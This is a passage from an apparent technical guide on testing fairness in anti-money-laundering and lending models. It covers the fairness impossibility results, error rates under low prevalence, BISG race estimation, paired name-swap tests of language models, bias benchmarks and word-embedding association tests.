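A short calculation connects the false positive rate, precision and detection. Each correct alert comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones, which is 12.5 in group A. The number of correct alerts is the detection rate times the number of launderers. If launderers make up a share *p* of the group, known as the prevalence, innocent people make up 1 − *p*. Dividing the false alerts by the number of innocent people gives:

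FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

For group A, the false positive rate is 0.002 ÷ 0.998 × 12.5 × 0.8, or 2.0%. Group B has 37.5 false alerts for each correct one, so its rate is 6.0%. Chouldechova (2017) used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that two groups with different prevalence and equal precision can't also have both equal false positive rates and equal detection rates.

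The groups in the example have the same prevalence, so the equation doesn't require their false positive rates to differ. They differ because the system is less accurate for group B. If group B had 40 launderers instead of 20, its prevalence would be 0.4%, and the bank could equalize any two of the measures across the groups, but not all of them.

| What matches group A | Launderers caught in B, of 40 | False alerts in B | Detection | False positive rate | Precision |
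|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and precision | 32 | 400 | 80% | **4.0%** | 7.4% |
| False positive rate and precision | 16 | 200 | **40%** | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Detection and false positive rate | 32 | 200 | 80% | 2.0% | **13.8%** |

In the first row, innocent people in group B face twice the risk of a false alert. In the second, the bank misses 24 launderers in group B. In the last row, which looks best, an alert on somebody in group A is about half as likely to be right as an alert on somebody in group B. The bank is therefore acting on weaker evidence against group A, and its analysts would have a reason to take alerts on group B more seriously.

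Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that doesn't depend on a threshold. They started with a score that equals the true probability of guilt in each group, so that 5% of people with a score of 0.05 are guilty. They then required the average score of innocent people to be the same in both groups, and likewise for guilty people. All three conditions can hold only if prevalence is the same in both groups or the score predicts guilt perfectly.

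If the guilty people in a group have an average score of *x* and the innocent people have an average score of *y*, the group's overall average is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, where *p* is the prevalence of guilt in the group. Calibration makes that average equal to *p*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*. If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *x* and *y*, the equation holds for both only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which means the score never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal prevalence.

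Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. The developer answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, scores that were equally precise for both groups had to produce different error rates.

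Requiring equal selection rates doesn't avoid the problem either. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that when prevalence differs, no score can be calibrated and also have the same distribution in both groups. They also prove that if the groups' data differ in some way, a model that passes any finite list of fairness tests can still fail another. A supplier's claim that its product "passed all fairness tests" therefore means little unless the supplier says which tests it ran.

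Better prediction eases the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, start from a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole and show that:

score imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(group B | guilty) − P(group B | innocent)]

Score imbalance is the weighted average difference in score between equally guilty or equally innocent people in the two groups. Miscalibration is the weighted average difference in guilt between people with the same score. With 40 launderers in group B and 20 in group A, group B has about 67% of the launderers and 50% of the innocent people, so the bracket, which is the difference between those shares, is about 0.17. If the bank halves the score's mean squared error, it halves the total on the left.

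That total can be zero even when a system is unfair, because it is a net figure. In the original example, half of the launderers and half of the innocent people belong to group B, which makes the total zero. Group B still has more false alerts, and its alerts are less precise. Both problems harm group B, but they enter the sum with opposite signs and cancel out.

### Which measure should prevail

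The first row of the last table is the hard case. Group B really has twice the prevalence of group A, and alerts are equally precise for both groups, but 4.0% of innocent people in group B face an alert, compared with 2.0% in group A.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that this difference is not unfair in itself. He imagines a teacher who marks two classes by the same standard. In each class, 80% of the B grades she gives are correct. In the first class, 20 students deserve an A and 2 of them wrongly get a B, an error rate of 10%. In the second, 10 students deserve an A and 4 of them wrongly get a B, a rate of 40%. Long attributes the gap entirely to the different numbers of A and B papers in the two classes. He says that to equalise the rates, the teacher would have to treat equally convincing papers differently.

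On this view, fairness requires a calibrated score and a threshold that reflects the harm of each kind of mistake. If the bank weighs only those harms, it should flag a customer when

probability of guilt > harm of a false alert ÷ (harm of a false alert + harm of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alert, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. In the original example, group A's alerts are above this cut-off on average, with a precision of 7.4%, but group B's are below it, at 2.6%. Long accepts different thresholds if the same mistake does more harm to one group. For instance, freezing an account may do more harm when its owner has no savings elsewhere.

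Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration bears on what a bank should believe about a customer, while fairness is usually about how to treat people. Unequal error rates are a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the system is compounding an earlier injustice, though they don't prove that the treatment is unfair.

Error rates also measure the burden on innocent customers, which calibration leaves out. If every alert freezes an account for five days, and alerts wrongly flag 2% of innocent customers in group A and 4% in group B, the average innocent customer loses 0.1 days in group A and 0.2 in group B. This is true even if an alert is equally likely to be correct in both groups. Chouldechova makes the same calculation for prison sentences. She multiplies the extra punishment for a high score by the gap in error rates to get the difference in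 average punishment.

The best objection to using error rates is that they depend on the risk of everyone in a group, while a small change to the threshold affects only the cases near it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of "infra-marginality". Even a calibrated score with the same threshold for every group can produce unequal false positive rates, so it is hard to tell from the gap alone whether it reflects discrimination or a real difference in risk.

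Long's argument is stronger in lending than in money-laundering work, where Hellman's suspicion is the better starting point. A lender eventually learns which borrowers default, so it can check whether a score means the same thing for each group, at least among the people it approved. A bank that believes group B has 40 launderers usually got that number from past investigations, and investigators may have looked harder at group B. If they did, equal precision does not justify the higher false positive rate.

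None of these measures accounts for how serious each mistake is. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that statistical criteria do not specify whose errors count or how the harm grows with the number of mistakes. An alert that an analyst clears in ten minutes, without the customer knowing, counts the same as one that blocks a rent payment. A bank could calculate the rates separately for alerts that led to a delayed payment or a closed account.

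### Too few true cases

The 80% detection rate in each group is based on only 20 launderers, 16 of whom were caught. The 95% confidence interval for each rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so the system could be considerably better at catching launderers in one group without the bank noticing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between detection rates of 80% and 70%, the bank would need about 290 known launderers in each group. At a prevalence of 0.2%, that means nearly 150,000 customers per group.

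False positive rates are much easier to measure because there are many innocent customers. The intervals are about 1.8% to 2.3% for group A and 5.6% to 6.5% for group B, so the gap is not plausibly due to chance.

Even a very large dataset can have very few true cases in some groups. The synthetic data that Multerer and colleagues used contain about 5.1 million payments, of which 5,177 are suspicious. Austria accounts for 38,534 of the payments, about 42 of them suspicious. The researchers kept 17% of the data for testing, so the test set would contain about seven suspicious Austrian payments if they were spread evenly.

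Training adds more random variation, because the same model trained twice can make different mistakes. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) recommends training a model at least ten times and reporting the range of results.

A bank can make up for a shortage of real cases by planting artificial ones. Huyut's sanctions test included 200 listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, and fuzzy matching found 69% of them. The confidence interval is about 62% to 75%, which is narrow enough to show a serious weakness. Planted cases work well for names because the tester knows how people spell them, but they are less convincing for money laundering because the tester has to guess how launderers in each group behave.

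### Misses that nobody discovers

In practice, the bank in the example would not know about the four launderers it missed in each group. It investigates alerts, so it can calculate precision. It can also closely estimate the false positive rate by treating everyone without a confirmed case as innocent, because four hidden launderers among almost 10,000 people barely change the result. But it can't calculate the detection rate, because it doesn't know that there were 20 launderers to catch.

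Partial information can make the measurement worse. Suppose the police later tell the bank about three of the four launderers it missed in group A, but nobody investigates group B. The bank's records now show that it caught 16 of 19 in group A, or 84%, and 16 of 16 in group B. The system appears to work better for group B only because nobody looked for its mistakes there.

To address this, the bank can investigate a random sample of customers who did not trigger an alert. In group A, though, a sample of 500 of the 9,784 unflagged customers has only about a 19% chance of including any of the four launderers. The bank can improve its chances by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, then giving those cases less weight in the calculation to correct for the oversampling. It also helps to sample the alerts that a model clears, as Huyut advises, since true cases should be more common among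 them than among customers in general.

Lenders have the reverse problem. If "flagged" means refused, a missed case is a borrower who got a loan and defaulted, which the lender finds out about. But the lender never learns how many of the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't directly measure its false positive rate, the figure that matters most to an applicant who was wrongly turned away.

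### Estimating race from surname and address

To compare error rates by group, a firm must know which group each customer belongs to. US lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not collect customers' race, according to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, and European firms face legal limits on handling such data. Researchers often lack this data too. The Rwandan study reported no error rates by group because its synthetic data had no realistic information on region or type of customer.

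US lenders and regulators often estimate a customer's race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census data on how common the customer's surname is among people of each race with census data on the racial make-up of the area where the customer lives.

P(race | surname, area) = P(surname | race) × P(race | area) ÷ the sum of the same product for all races

Suppose 3 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people have a certain surname, and a customer with that surname lives in an area that is 40% Black and 60% white. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the area gives 0.003 × 0.4 = 0.0012 for Black people and 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 for white people. The estimated probability that the customer is Black is therefore 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0006), or 67%. If she moves to an area that is 10% Black and 90% white, the estimate falls to 25%.

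*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG is right about 80% to 85% of the time, but often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white. The formula also assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is untrue wherever families with the same origins live near each other. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds that the census undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) found that errors within a given subgroup tend to be in the same direction, so using more customers doesn't remove them.

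Even correct probabilities can hide much of a gap. Suppose the bank in the example doesn't know who is in group A or B, but surnames and addresses divide its customers into two equal pools. One pool is 90% group B and the other is 10% group B. With true false positive rates of 2.0% and 6.0%, the pools have rates of 5.6% and 2.4%. A common method counts everyone in both groups, weighted by probability:

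Group B: 0.9 × 5.6% + 0.1 × 2.4% = 5.3%

Group A: 0.1 × 5.6% + 0.9 × 2.4% = 2.7%

The measured gap is 2.6 percentage points rather than 4 because some of each group's alerts are counted towards the other group. The bank could instead assign customers to a group only if their probability of belonging to it is above 80%. That gives rates of 5.6% and 2.4% here, which is closer to the truth. In real data, however, many customers fall below 80% for every group and drop out of the comparison.

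*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found an error of similar size in actual small-business lending. BISG's mistakes about Black Americans made racial gaps in loan approval look 43% smaller than they were. A lender that passes a test based on BISG may therefore still have a substantial gap.

The error does not always make the gap smaller. If a system raises more alerts on everyone in certain neighbourhoods, whatever their race, BISG can attribute part of the neighbourhood effect to race.

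*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduces BIRDiE, a statistical correction that uses differences between surnames to estimate how outcomes vary by race. McCartan and Fisher report that, in a test on North Carolina voter records where race is known, BIRDiE cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The correction assumes that a surname has no effect of its own on the outcome once race and address are taken into account. That assumption is reasonable for party registration, but it fails for software that reads names, such as a sanctions system that stops people because their surname resembles one on a list.

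Despite these problems, the use of estimated race is spreading from lending to insurance. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note that New York's insurance guidance and Colorado's draft testing rules both contemplate it. In lending, *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that US financial institutions have basic safeguards but test for discrimination in widely different ways, and that interviewees did their work mainly in response to regulators' examinations.

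BISG is also of little use for many of the groups that matter in compliance, because it relies on US census tables and does not estimate religion or nationality. For name-matching software, a bank can often group customers by the language their names come from instead of guessing their ethnicity. An Arabic name can cause the same false alert whether the customer is Muslim or Christian.

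## Testing by changing one detail of the input

In a paired test, a bank runs the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the name, and compares the results. The right answer should be the same for both versions, so the bank doesn't have to know whether the customer is a launderer. It doesn't have to know which group the customer belongs to either. To compare error rates by group, the bank would need to know every customer's group and, for some measures, which customers were guilty.

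This test is unsuitable for some uses, such as sanctions matching, where the name is the evidence and changing it can change the right answer. Planted cases like Huyut's work better there.

### Running a paired test

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an LLM that reviews money-laundering alerts treats customers with Arabic names differently. It first has to choose which details to change. If it changes only the name in the file of a customer called Samira Haddad, her birthplace and transfers to Lebanon still reveal her background, so the test measures only what the name adds to those clues. If the bank changes those details too, it alters facts that may matter to an investigator. A reasonable compromise is to test the name on records with few other clues and to test the other details separately.

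Next, the bank builds matched cases, with every record appearing under both kinds of name. This is easy to get wrong. In a side experiment on job applications, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions and found an apparent disadvantage of 0.32 for Black names. But the Black and white names in that smaller sample were on different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared matched applications. The bank should also use many names from each group, because results from a single pair may not apply to other names.

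An LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the bank runs each version several times and takes the most common answer. Ten runs of one record still count as one record, because treating them as ten separate cases would make chance differences look significant.

Here are invented results for 1,000 records.

| | English name: escalate | English name: clear |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic name: escalate | 200 | 60 |
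| Arabic name: clear | 20 | 720 |

The flip rate is the share of cases whose outcome changes, here (60 + 20) ÷ 1,000, or 8%. The direction of the flips also matters. The model escalates 60 records only under Arabic names and 20 only under English ones, so its escalation rate is 4 percentage points higher under Arabic names (26% versus 22%).

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. It uses only the 80 discordant pairs, meaning those with two different outcomes. If the name had no systematic effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is:

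(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 20)² ÷ 80 = 20

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. An exact calculation shows that 80 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 20 about once in 100,000 attempts.

Agarwal and colleagues used McNemar's test in their mortgage audit and corrected for testing 15 combinations of state and ethnic group in each model.

Detecting a smaller gap takes more records. If the model's decision differs within 8% of pairs and the real gap is 2 percentage points, the bank needs about 1,600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

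### Flips that cancel out

Suppose the bank tests a second model on the same records.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated only under the Arabic name | 60 | 40 |
| Escalated only under the English name | 20 | 40 |
| Flip rate | 8% | 8% |
| Gap in escalation rates | 4 points | 0 points |

An auditor who compared only the escalation rates would pass the second model, although changing the name changed the outcome in 80 cases. The model may be unstable, so that any small edit changes the outcome of a close case. Or the name may have effects that offset each other, for example if an Arabic name makes a cash business look more suspicious and a student account look less suspicious. Breaking the flips down by type of case can help distinguish these explanations.

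One model's rating changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in a medical study. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models how urgently emergency patients needed care, then asked again with each patient's gender and first name swapped. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, but the woman got the less urgent rating in 92 pairs for every 100 in which the man did. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the woman got the less urgent rating in 215 pairs for every 100 for the man, a clear pattern against women.

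### How many flips a harmless change causes

A flip rate means little unless the tester also knows how often the answer changes when the input is only reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

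The harmless edit used for comparison has to change about as much text as the edit being tested. In one task, a small Llama model changed about 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and about 14% when a paraphrase altered 60% of it. Comparing a one-word name swap with a heavily rewritten record would therefore make the name's effect look smaller than it is.

Rerunning the same prompt isn't a sufficient baseline either. Yang and colleagues revisited a medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style. In 14 of 24 combinations of model, task and edit, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no longer significant when compared with that of a paraphrase of similar length. The data covered only 100 cases, so the comparison could have missed small real effects. A paraphrase can also change the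 meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too high.

Comparing only flip rates can hide a bias. Suppose rewording the bank's records flips 80 answers in 1,000, with 40 in each direction. Swapping the names also flips 80, but 60 of those go against the Arabic names and 20 go in their favor, which shows a bias.

A flip rate also misses changes in a score that don't cross the decision threshold. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% probability into 38%. Few answers flipped because the model was nearly certain about most biographies. If its supplier provides scores, a bank should therefore compare them as well as the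 decisions.

Baselines can also mislead in the other direction. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on invented cases from ten fields, including loan approvals and insurance claims. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, while changing punctuation or replacing one word with a synonym flipped about 5%. They concluded that the demographic flips were within the noise.

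That conclusion is too optimistic. With a 5% baseline, a model would pass even if it flipped 2% of its decisions, all against the same group. Each model was tested on at most about 100 demographic pairs, so even the two models with no flips could have a true flip rate of 3%. Comparing demographic changes with changes to other irrelevant details is more useful. In investment recommendations, changing the credentials of the person giving the opinion flipped 22.6% of decisions.

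### Five financial language models

The largest paired test of models built for finance is reported in *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models* (Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026). It used a dictionary of substitutions to turn 16,969 sentences from financial news and statements into 125,161 altered pairs. The substitutions covered gender, race (including nationality) and physical or mental traits. For example, "The CEO said he was confident" became "The CEO said she was confident". Five models labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral, and any change of label counted as a failure.

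| Model | Failures, one trait changed | Failures, two traits changed | Share of two-trait failures that single changes did not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA | 3.99% | 3.23% | 4% |
| FinGPT | 6.05% | 5.97% | 31% |
| FinBERT | 0.58% | 0.75% | 30% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.60% | 0.75% | 30% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.60% | 0.75% | 30% |

FinMA and FinGPT are generative models with about seven billion parameters. The other three are much smaller classifiers, which can only choose a label. The classifiers' low failure rates are encouraging, but a low failure rate alone doesn't show that a model is good, since one that labelled every sentence "neutral" would never fail this test.

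Testing one trait at a time can miss problems, as the last column shows. In four of the models, about 30% of the failures found by changing two traits together, such as "he" to "she" and "American" to "Asian", did not appear when the researchers made either change alone.

Failures were rare, so most of the computing time went on pairs that revealed nothing. The researchers therefore used a cheap model to choose which pairs to run first on an expensive one. They ran every pair through DistilRoBERTa and measured how far its probabilities moved, even if its label stayed the same. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for completely different ones. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities before and after the change, and *m* is the average of the two, then:

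distance = √[½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* ÷ *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* ÷ *m*)]

If a model's probabilities for two possible labels change from 95% and 5% to 85% and 15%, the distance is about 0.14. Testing FinMA on the pairs in order of distance, starting with the largest, revealed 73% of its failures in the first 20% of pairs and 90% in the first 40%. A random order would have revealed about 20% and 40% of the failures at those points.

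The method did not work for FinGPT. After testing 40% of the pairs, it had found a share of FinGPT's failures about 6 percentage points lower than a random order would find. A bank could use the method to find examples of failures quickly, but it should still test a random sample to estimate the failure rate, because the pairs the method picks can't give a fair estimate.

The three classifiers shared more than 94% of their failures, so results from one carried over well to the others. DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa failed on exactly the same pairs, which is surprising for two different models and could mean there was an error in the experiment.

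The failure rates are an uncertain measure of bias. Hadj Kacem and colleagues did not measure how often paraphrasing alone changes a model's label, and some of their substitutions changed the meaning. The dictionary lists "CEO" and "Assistant" as a gender swap, but a chief executive's resignation is worse news for a company than an assistant's. The models also classified the tone of news, not customer risk. A wrong label could affect adverse media screening, but the experiment did not measure how often.

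### Separating nationality from behaviour

Changing only the name or country on a record tests whether that detail alone affects the model's output, but not how behaviour that differs between countries affects it. Multerer and colleagues, from the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, measured both effects.

Let F(*x*, *y*) be the share of payments a model would flag if customers had country *x* on file and behaved like customers from country *y*. To compare country A with country B:

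Total effect = F(A, A) − F(B, B)

Direct effect = F(A, B) − F(B, B)

Indirect effect = F(A, A) − F(A, B)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In the earlier example, F(A, A) was 6%, F(B, B) was 2% and F(A, B) was 3%, which gave a direct effect of 1 point and an indirect effect of 3.

The split between direct and indirect effects can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the model would flag 4% of customers from B if they behaved like those from A. Changing behaviour first then gives an indirect effect of 2 points and a direct effect of 2 points. The two orders give different results whenever the model treats the same behaviour differently depending on the country, so an auditor should choose the order before seeing the results.

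Nobody can observe F(A, B), because no customer has one country's record and another country's habits. Multerer and colleagues estimated it with a second model that predicted behaviour from the country and other details. They summarised behaviour as a single number based on how many payments an account made and how much money it moved.

The three models tested classify payments, not text. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, while GIN and PNA are neural networks that also use the links between accounts. In the table, an effect of +49% for a country means that the model would flag 49% more payments if they came from that country instead of the United States.

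| | XGBoost | GIN | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score (F1) without country and behaviour | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Detection score (F1) with country and behaviour | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Flip rate when every country becomes the US | 0.15% | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| Payments flagged when every country becomes the US | 0.248% | 0.093% | 0.035% |
| Median total effect | +49% | −22% | −6% |
| Median direct effect | −1% | −14% | +9% |
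| Median indirect effect | +51% | −14% | −15% |

F1 combines precision and the detection rate in one score, where 1 is perfect. The medians cover 21 countries and do not add up exactly, because each effect's median can come from a different country.

Because alerts are so rare, even a low flip rate can be large relative to the alert rate. XGBoost changed its decision on 15 of every 10,000 payments, but it flagged only about 25 of every 10,000 with the country set to the US. A bank should therefore compare the number of flips with both the number of alerts and the number of payments.

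GIN's medians don't show how widely its direct effects varied, from −79% for Canada to +590% for Saudi Arabia. In the synthetic data, 0.45% of Saudi payments and 0.10% of US payments were labelled as laundering, so the model may have learned a real pattern in the data. The result is not evidence about the real Saudi Arabia, but it shows that a large direct effect can come from accurate learning. A bank would still have to decide whether it may treat a customer differently for that reason.

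XGBoost's median direct effect is almost zero, so it would do well in a test that changed only the country. But the median total effect would raise its flags from about 25 to 37 per 10,000 payments, with nearly all of the increase coming through behaviour. No formula can settle whether this route is fair. If the behaviour doesn't help to find launderers, using it burdens innocent customers without any benefit.

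A bank could apply the same idea to an LLM by changing the nationality in one set of records and the pattern of payments in another. The results would probably be quite different, since the model may also react to the wording of the payment references.

### What else a name signals

People infer class and age from names, as well as ethnicity. In five surveys, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, found that Americans tended to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes. Telling respondents the person's education did not remove the difference in perceived class between Black and white people. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly suggested an age, and that people more often read older-sounding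 names as white.

A gap between names is a fair measure of what happens to real applicants, because their names carry all of these associations. To isolate the effect of race, a lender needs names that are similar in perceived class and age. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and of 26 other characteristics for 336 of them. The ratings come from people, and a model's associations may differ.

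Different ways of signalling the same group can also produce different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers compared with a request without one.

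The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the same kind of signal was used, but the correlation between different kinds of signal for the same group was only about 0.66. The kind of signal mattered more than the group it indicated. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. A firm should test the signals that appear in its own files, because a model that shows no bias when tested with names may still be biased in its response to dialect.

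### Unrealistic cases and unequal outcomes

Altered cases may be unrealistic. Firms can ask an LLM to write them, but it may add stereotypes along with the new identity, so *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) suggests that people check a sample. Some test formats can't show whether a model is biased. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank applications that were identical except for the names, the result was always a tie, as it was when only a hobby differed. When the applications differed more, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. Tests that show cases side by side therefore have to rotate their order.

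A test can also be too weak to detect a real disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by planting disparities of known size in the rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but their estimate for one of 0.10 was 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. A bank can check its own test by adding a few points to one group's scores and seeing whether the test detects the change.

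A model can pass every paired test and still produce unequal outcomes. The rule that adds ten points for regular transfers abroad would pass because it doesn't use names, but it still burdens migrants more. Conversely, in the emergency test, swapping the gender revealed a pattern against women, even though DeepSeek's ratings matched later hospital admissions about equally well for men and women. A bank therefore needs both paired tests and error rates by group.

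### General bias benchmarks

Developers often publish scores on general bias benchmarks. One of the best known, BBQ, contains questions that a model might answer by relying on a stereotype, such as which of two men, one young and one elderly, has trouble remembering things when the text doesn't say. Others, such as StereoSet, test whether a model is more likely to choose stereotyped wording. Basu and Chakraborty note that a model can associate nurses with women and still judge job applicants fairly, or pass a stereotype test and still change its decisions when an applicant's name changes.

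The benchmarks also give conflicting results. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models by three methods. The first measured accuracy on BBQ. The second used an LLM to judge the models' answers to loaded questions, such as why people of a certain nationality "always act so entitled". The third compared how positive or negative a model's text was when only the nationality or gender in the prompt changed.

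For nationality bias, Llama-3.1-8B ranked last on BBQ, second with the LLM judge and third on tone. Mistral Large did well only on BBQ. For gender bias, Flan-T5-XL ranked first with the LLM judge and last on tone.

One BBQ question helps explain the disagreement. The speaker took a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event, and wished he had taken only the Iranian because "the other one" was rude to the guests. The British friend was therefore the rude one, but Llama's response was that the question could not be answered, which counted as wrong on BBQ. This mistake shows excessive caution or poor reading more than bias against British or Iranian people.

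The other methods also have weaknesses. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, was also one of the five models being ranked. It scored "They are competitive" above a longer, more careful answer to a question about why men are obsessed with sports. The comparison of tone used 31 nationalities, with only about ten prompts for each, and took the largest difference between any two. With 465 pairs, that difference could be large by chance, like the range across six names in Morla and colleagues' early draft.

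An LLM judge can also change its verdict because of the quality of the text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on clean and noisy versions of the same answer. It counts how often a judge finds bias only in the noisy version and how often only in the clean one, then tests the difference between the two counts with the method used for discordant pairs. This measures whether a judge's verdicts are stable, not whether they are correct.

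Berrayana and colleagues tested only five models, none of them frontier models at the time, and compared the rankings by eye. Their results are still a good reason not to choose a model based on one benchmark score. A paired test on a bank's own records is a much more direct measure of how a model will treat alerts about that bank's customers.

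## Measuring bias inside the model

A paired test shows how a model treats the cases in the test. If the bank later rewrites the prompt, gives the model another task or retrains it on the bank's own files, the results may no longer apply. Some auditors therefore also examine the numbers inside the model for bias that could appear later.

Models can also behave better on tasks that resemble tests of bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) scored how often models' answers followed a stereotype, with 0.5 as neutral. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on question answering, so its answers mostly went against the stereotype. But safety training left stereotyped associations in place on tasks that looked less like a test. An auditor could discover this by testing more kinds of tasks, but couldn't test every kind.

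### Comparing groups of words

An embedding gives similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways, so a tester can check whether some names are closer than others to words about crime. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word *w* gets a score:

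*s*(*w*) = average cosine similarity to the words in A − average cosine similarity to the words in B

The effect size then compares the two target sets:

effect size = (average *s* in X − average *s* in Y) ÷ standard deviation of *s* across all the target words

In this invented example, X is Susan and Peter, Y is Samira and Omar, A is "honest" and "reliable", and B is "fraud" and "criminal".

| Name | Average similarity to A | Average similarity to B | *s* |
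|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Peter | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Samira | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Omar | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The average is 0.14 for the English names and 0.04 for the Arabic ones. The standard deviation is 0.054, so the effect size is about 1.9, out of a maximum of 2.

A large effect size can come from a small difference. If every *s* in the table were a tenth as big, the effect size would still be 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink too. The result may also be due to chance. There are six ways to split four names into a first pair and a second pair, so a random split would produce this result one time in six. Real tests use more names for this reason.

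Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings built from web text. Names typical of white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Men's names were closer to career words and women's to family words, with an effect size of 1.81.

Embeddings also contain accurate statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job. A high score can therefore reflect a real pattern, although a lender shouldn't apply that pattern to an individual.

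### Scoring and altering single words

WEAT compares sets of words. To score a single word, researchers subtract the embedding of "woman" from that of "man", "she" from "he", and so on for other pairs that differ mainly in gender. They call the main direction these differences share the bias direction. A word's score is its cosine similarity to that direction, so a word such as "nurse", which has no gender by definition, should score 0.

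Hard debiasing is a method for removing the bias direction from an embedding. If *w* is a word's embedding and *g* is the bias direction, scaled to length 1, the new embedding is:

*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

The dot product *w* · *g* measures how far the word lies along the bias direction, and the formula subtracts that much. The method also adjusts pairs such as "man" and "woman" so that neutral words are equally close to both.

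### The regulator's test

In the FCA research note *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) used these methods to look for bias related to gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background in six embeddings. GloVe, word2vec and Spacy store one fixed embedding for each word, while BERT, SBERT and GPT2 compute embeddings on request, normally for a word in context or a whole sentence.

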